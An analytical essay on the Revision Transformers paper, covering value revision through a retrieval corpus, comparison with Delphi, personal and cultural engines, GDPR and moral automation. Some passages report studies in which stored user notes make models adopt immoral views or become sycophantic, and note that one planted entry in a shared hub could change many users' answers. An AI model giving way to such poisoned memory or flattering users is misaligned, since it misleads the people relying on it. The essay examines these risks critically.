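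Taken at face value, the scores mean Delphi gets about 2% of the questions wrong, compared with 14% for RiT with the full corpus and 9% for i²RiT. A version of Delphi built on the much smaller T5-large still scored 97.5% on the validation questions, so model size doesn't explain the gap. Delphi did have more training data, including 966,196 free-form judgments, many of which come from the same source as the yes/no statements.

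Fine-tuning is therefore clearly better at reproducing one fixed set of judgments when plenty of labeled data is available. The case for RiT still holds because it rests on easy revision, but readers should know how much accuracy a user might give up for it. The paper discusses Delphi's drawbacks but doesn't report its score alongside RiT's.

RiT's 86% is not comparable with the 86.9% that Delphi reached after training on 0.1% of the data, because the size of Delphi's test set (98,627 items) indicates that its result concerns free-form judgments. The fairest comparison between the two methods would be to fine-tune T0 on the 29,825 entries in the iRiT corpus, which nobody appears to have done.

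### Similar questions and shared values

The test questions seem to closely resemble the stored ones, which makes high scores easier to reach. Crowdworkers wrote Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb for 104,000 situations, nearly three per situation on average, and people often state common norms in similar words. The iRiT corpus, with fewer than 30,000 entries, still had a match above 0.875 for almost nine in ten test questions. A user's corrections are unlikely to cover that user's future questions as well.

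Friedrich and colleagues don't report how many test questions are near-copies of training entries, or whether the two versions of a norm always stayed in the same part of the dataset. If the two versions were separated, the best match for some test questions would be their own opposite. Other researchers could check both points and score RiT again without the near-copies. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues offer the Norm Bank to anyone who fills in a request form, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, the public code repository for Delphi.

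The most important omission is that the experiments include no simulated user who disagrees with the people who wrote the correct answers. "Revision Transformers" raises the possibility that a user may want to revise a model "according to any other specific culture", but the simulated feedback and the test labels come from the same dataset, whose annotators were mainly educated white Americans.

To test personalization, researchers would need at least two groups who disagree about the same questions. Each group would fill its own corpus, and the same language model would have to answer new questions the way each group wants. Reversing the verdicts on a set of disputed subjects would be an easier first step. It would show whether T0 follows a correction that contradicts its original answer as readily as one that agrees with it.

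## Letting users set a model's values

Friedrich and colleagues want users to align a model with their own values while they use it. RiT can show a user the entry it retrieved from the revision corpus along with its answer, and a user who disagrees can edit the corpus. The model is therefore aligned with one person's values, and that person also decides what counts as a mistake.

### From correcting reasons to correcting values

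This continues the group's work on explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's reasons as well as its answers. Teso and Kersting (2018) introduced the idea in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* because a model can be right for the wrong reasons. Friedrich gives an example in *Pragmatic AI for less bias and more fairness*, a profile of his research. An image classifier may call an animal a wolf because it is in a forest, and a dog because it is in a home. The classifier would get most photographs right, so a user who checked only its answers could easily miss the problem.

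In Teso and Kersting's method, the model predicts a label for an example and highlights the parts of the input that contributed to the prediction. If the label is wrong, the user supplies the right one. If the label is right but the highlighted parts are irrelevant, the user marks those parts. The program then makes copies of the example with the same label but with the marked parts changed, and retrains the model on them. For the wolf, these could be pictures of the same animal against other backgrounds.

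*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the four RiT authors, compares six methods of this kind. One test used images of digits with a small square that indicated the correct answer during training but not during testing. The uncorrected model classified 78.9% of the test images correctly, and the six methods raised this to between 96.6% and 99.1%. None of them improved accuracy on a set of medical images.

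Another of the group's projects, *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022), came closer to RiT. It introduced a text classifier that explains how it classified a review by showing a similar example, which the user can replace. In one demonstration, a user replaced a long complaint about customer service with "They offer a bad service." This made the explanation clearer without reducing accuracy (93.64% before and 93.79% after).

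RiT keeps the readable example that a user can inspect and replace, but it doesn't retrain the model. It also misses the case that motivated Teso and Kersting, in which a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. RiT doesn't prompt the user for feedback when the answer is right and the memory has a similar entry, even if that entry is a bad reason for the answer.

### What the retrieved entry explains

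Friedrich says in his slides that RiT offers "some explainability for free", because users can check which context it used. This tells them what the language model received, but it doesn't prove that the retrieved entry caused the answer, since the model might have answered the same way without it.

The paper's scores suggest that this is common. T0 alone gets 63% of the verdicts right, and RiT with the full corpus gets 14% wrong. Even if T0 alone got all of that 14% right, at least 49% of the questions would get the right verdict both with and without the revision engine. For those questions, the entry didn't change the verdict.

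Friedrich and colleagues suggest also showing users the model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each part of the input. Their earlier comparison of correction methods is a reason for caution, because a user who sees only one such measure may think a problem is solved when it isn't. After one method had corrected the digit classifier, the score for reliance on the misleading square fell from 23.1% to 0% under the explanation technique used for the correction, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% under a second technique.

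A more direct check is to ask the question again without the entry, and once more with an unrelated entry, a control that the paper's experiments lack. The unrelated entry is useful because the form of a prompt can strongly affect the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that the way of asking for a verdict was the largest cause of changed verdicts. If only the relevant entry changes the answer, the user has good evidence that its content was responsible. This would take two extra answers per question, which is practical if the user only checks occasionally.

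### Personal engines

Friedrich and colleagues call the revision engine "Plug & Play", meaning that nearly any user could attach a personal one to a shared model. Their experiments did not include users who disagree with the dataset, but newer research gives some idea of what would happen with such users.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, studied commercial memory systems, which store notes about a user and add them to later prompts. They took 200 moral questions on which crowdworkers strongly agreed. For each one, a language model invented a norm that could lead someone to endorse the immoral action, and a simulated user expressed this norm in a conversation. The researchers then put the question to several models. GPT-5.2 gave these results:

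| Added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% |
| The whole conversation | 89.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 78.6% |
| Notes from MemOS | 62.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 55.7% |

When given Mem0's notes, which averaged only 47 tokens per question, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view on 41.2% of the questions it had answered correctly on its own. So stored values can still change the moral judgments of a model much newer than T0, even when nearly everyone would reject those values.

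Bensal and colleagues count every switch as a failure, but a RiT user who sincerely held the norm would count it as a success and be disappointed that the model kept its own verdict more than half the time. RiT might do better for this user, because its entries can contain the desired answer and not just a note about the user's beliefs.

The notes probably had more influence than the full conversation because they left out the assistant's objections. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides, the share of switched answers fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. A RiT entry usually contains only the user's correction, so it is one-sided in the same way.

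This matters because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users when they shouldn't. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations. A memory profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice 45% more sycophantic, Claude Sonnet 4's 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini's 16%. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, so the effect isn't inevitable.

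Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as inappropriate only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also increased it, while long analytical text slightly reduced it, so some of the effect seems to come from personal context in general and not from the particular user's views.

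RiT would probably cause less of this than a full profile, since by default it adds only one entry, and only when that entry is very similar to the question. But nothing in its design restricts the corpus to values. A user could store a false medical claim as easily as a view about eating meat. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that Delphi already mixes values with factual claims. For example, it labels drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is health advice.

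An entry can also affect questions that the person who wrote it didn't have in mind. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that models widely apply irrelevant stored preferences and so misread what the user wants. Their remedy, which has the model reason about whether a preference applies, fixed 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a commercial assistant. RiT's similarity threshold is a cruder safeguard. Friedrich acknowledges the risk in the profile, asking, "Am I perhaps overwriting other values that I don't want to overwrite?"

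The paper's answer to such worries is that people generally decide what counts as an adequate revision. That is reasonable for contested values, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't notice that the model has become too agreeable.

### Cultural engines and a shared hub

Friedrich and colleagues also suggest giving each language or cultural subgroup its own revision engine on top of a common model. This is a form of what *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls steerable pluralism, which means using context to steer a model toward a particular perspective. Other researchers have tried steering models without a stored corpus. For example, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes earlier work that used prompts to align medical triage decisions with six different moral attributes.

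The best evidence for cultural engines comes from a separate project, *IREA* (Han, Yeom and Kim, 2026), which retrieved rules of thumb to help models judge short stories. On NormAd, a dataset about norms in different cultures, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1% without any rule. Adding the most similar rule, found by an ordinary similarity search like RiT's, raised this to 91.0%. *IREA*'s own method reached 95.3%. It first has a language model rewrite each story and rule as a situation and a behavior, so that the search compares texts of the same kind.

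The result was worse on Scruples, a dataset of personal moral dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.7% without a rule and 68.6% with the most similar rule. When Han and colleagues drew the rule from an independent collection of 2,000, accuracy fell to 66.3%. The model scored 86.2% with the rule written for each story, so it could use a good rule, but the search often failed to find one.

These searches had no similarity threshold, so they returned some bad matches that RiT would have rejected. Even so, a cultural engine is likely to work only if its entries cover the questions people ask. NormAd's collection contained a suitable rule for every story, which no real community could guarantee.

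A deeper problem is that people within a culture disagree. Talat and colleagues warn against treating the average moral judgment as the correct one. Their example is discrimination against Roma, which most people support in some parts of Europe. An engine filled with a country's most common views could reproduce that discrimination. Friedrich and colleagues could reply that subgroups and individuals can have their own engines. This would help people who know that they disagree and are willing to write corrections, but everyone else would get the majority's answers by default. Friedrich and colleagues leave evaluating RiT in different cultures to future research.

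*Revision Transformers* suggests that the "ultimate goal" might be a hub where users contribute engines or build them together. Users wouldn't have to start with an empty corpus, but they would be exposed to values they hadn't chosen entry by entry. Those values could influence their own. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people interacted with a model that favored either moral rules or the best overall consequences. Two weeks later, they still leaned more toward the principles of the model they had used. The follow-up analysis covered only about 120 people. If the effect holds up, someone who installs a popular engine may come to agree with its values and then see less reason to correct it.

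### Who decides which values are fixed

Friedrich and colleagues argue that RiT gives users back power that a few technology companies had acquired. They concede that without a convenient interface, people need technical skills to use it. With an openly available model such as Bloom, a skilled user could run the whole system. With a company's model, the company decides whether users can attach an engine, and the company's training of the model determines every answer for which the corpus has no entry.

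The proposal to keep some values in the parameters, where users cannot change them, further limits the claim. According to the paper, only a few companies and institutions can afford to retrain a model, so those organizations would still control the most important values.

There are good reasons to keep some values fixed. In his slides, Friedrich imagines an engine filled with Immanuel Kant's writings that, when asked about racism, replies that it is justified. RiT would be working as designed, since it would be reproducing views from its corpus, but few people would want a public chatbot to give that answer as advice.

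OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), models should serve what people value within firm boundaries set by OpenAI. This at least makes clear who sets the boundaries, which the RiT paper does not. RiT would give users a more direct way to change the values that such boundaries leave open, because they could edit individual entries.

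Neither arrangement gives users a say in the boundaries. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that a shared safety policy can't always preserve all disagreement, and that collective and democratic methods should make the resulting choice legitimate. This argument applies well to RiT, where personal engines can handle questions on which people may reasonably differ, but a community still has to decide together which questions those are.

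GPT-5.2's results with Mem0 confirm that storing a value in the parameters does little to protect it from a contrary note in the prompt. Ordinary details of a situation can also affect a model's answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that changes to a scenario typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. A developer who wanted to guarantee a fixed value would need a separate check on new memory entries or on the model's answers.

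The same check could help detect malicious corrections, a problem for which Friedrich and colleagues say RiT needs further methods. The danger depends on who can write to the corpus. Users of a private engine mostly risk misleading themselves, though they could also use it to get harmful answers. In a shared hub, one person could plant an entry that changes the answers thousands of users receive. The group tested faulty feedback in its earlier comparison of correction methods, but the RiT paper reports no such test.

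### The labor of correcting a model

Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that giving feedback takes work, but they argue that T0 already gets most verdicts right, so RiT needs corrections only when the model is wrong.

But RiT can't detect when an answer needs correcting, and with an empty corpus it would request feedback after every question. The user can ignore the requests that follow good answers, but has to read every answer to identify them. The requests become rarer as the corpus grows, and someone who cares about only a few subjects may soon have enough entries. For broad coverage, a shared engine would be more practical, but it would again raise the question of whose values it contains.

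### Data protection

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Friedrich and colleagues present RiT as "a first practical solution" for complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, because context can override what a model has learned.

This claim is too strong. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, under certain conditions, to have data erased. A RiT entry could make a model give the right birth date for someone, but the wrong date would remain in the parameters and could reappear if a question fell below the similarity threshold or if someone used the model without the engine that holds the entry. The person concerned is often not the user, and would need a correction in every engine attached to the model, including those of strangers. The paper's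 experiments concern moral judgments, so they do not test any of this.

The Italian authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. Nothing added after training can supply that legal basis. RiT could still be useful as a temporary filter in a company's own service, where one shared engine would cover all users.

RiT makes it easy to find and delete information in the revision corpus itself. But the corpus also creates a privacy risk, because a list of someone's moral corrections can reveal their religion or politics, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. A hub would need to keep these lists private or separate them from their authors' identities.

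### Should a model make moral judgments at all?

Talat and colleagues object to automating moral judgment at all, calling it "unsafe at any accuracy". They criticize Delphi, but most of their argument applies to any system that takes a short description and returns a verdict. They argue that such a verdict is always a claim about how things ought to be, even if the system's developers intended only to describe common opinion. They also argue that societies form their ethics through debate, that a model trained on past judgments can't take part in that debate, and that nobody is clearly accountable for what the model outputs.

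When a personal engine stores its user's own values, the user doesn't have to accept an average of other people's judgments and can contest an answer by changing the corpus. Accountability also improves, because users can take responsibility for the entries they wrote. These advantages apply only to questions the entries cover. On other questions, the answers still reflect the moral outlook the language model acquired in training.

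RiT does less to support debate. Talat and colleagues are concerned with disagreement between people, whereas a RiT user who disagrees with the model can settle the matter by editing an entry, without consulting anyone else. Someone who stores the view that a friend deserved harsh treatment will get answers that fit this view, and the friend has no chance to object. A shared engine could do better if its contributors had to discuss disputed entries, but the paper doesn't describe how they would work together.

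Much depends on how people use the answers. Talat and colleagues prefer a future in which models assist people who make their own decisions, and a personal engine fits that future if its owner treats the answers as advice. RiT would be much harder to defend in a system that makes decisions about other people, such as job applicants. Talat and colleagues note that the GDPR lets people challenge automated decisions that affect their rights or legitimate interests. RiT's record of the retrieved entry might help an applicant challenge a decision, but the corpus would still contain someone else's values.
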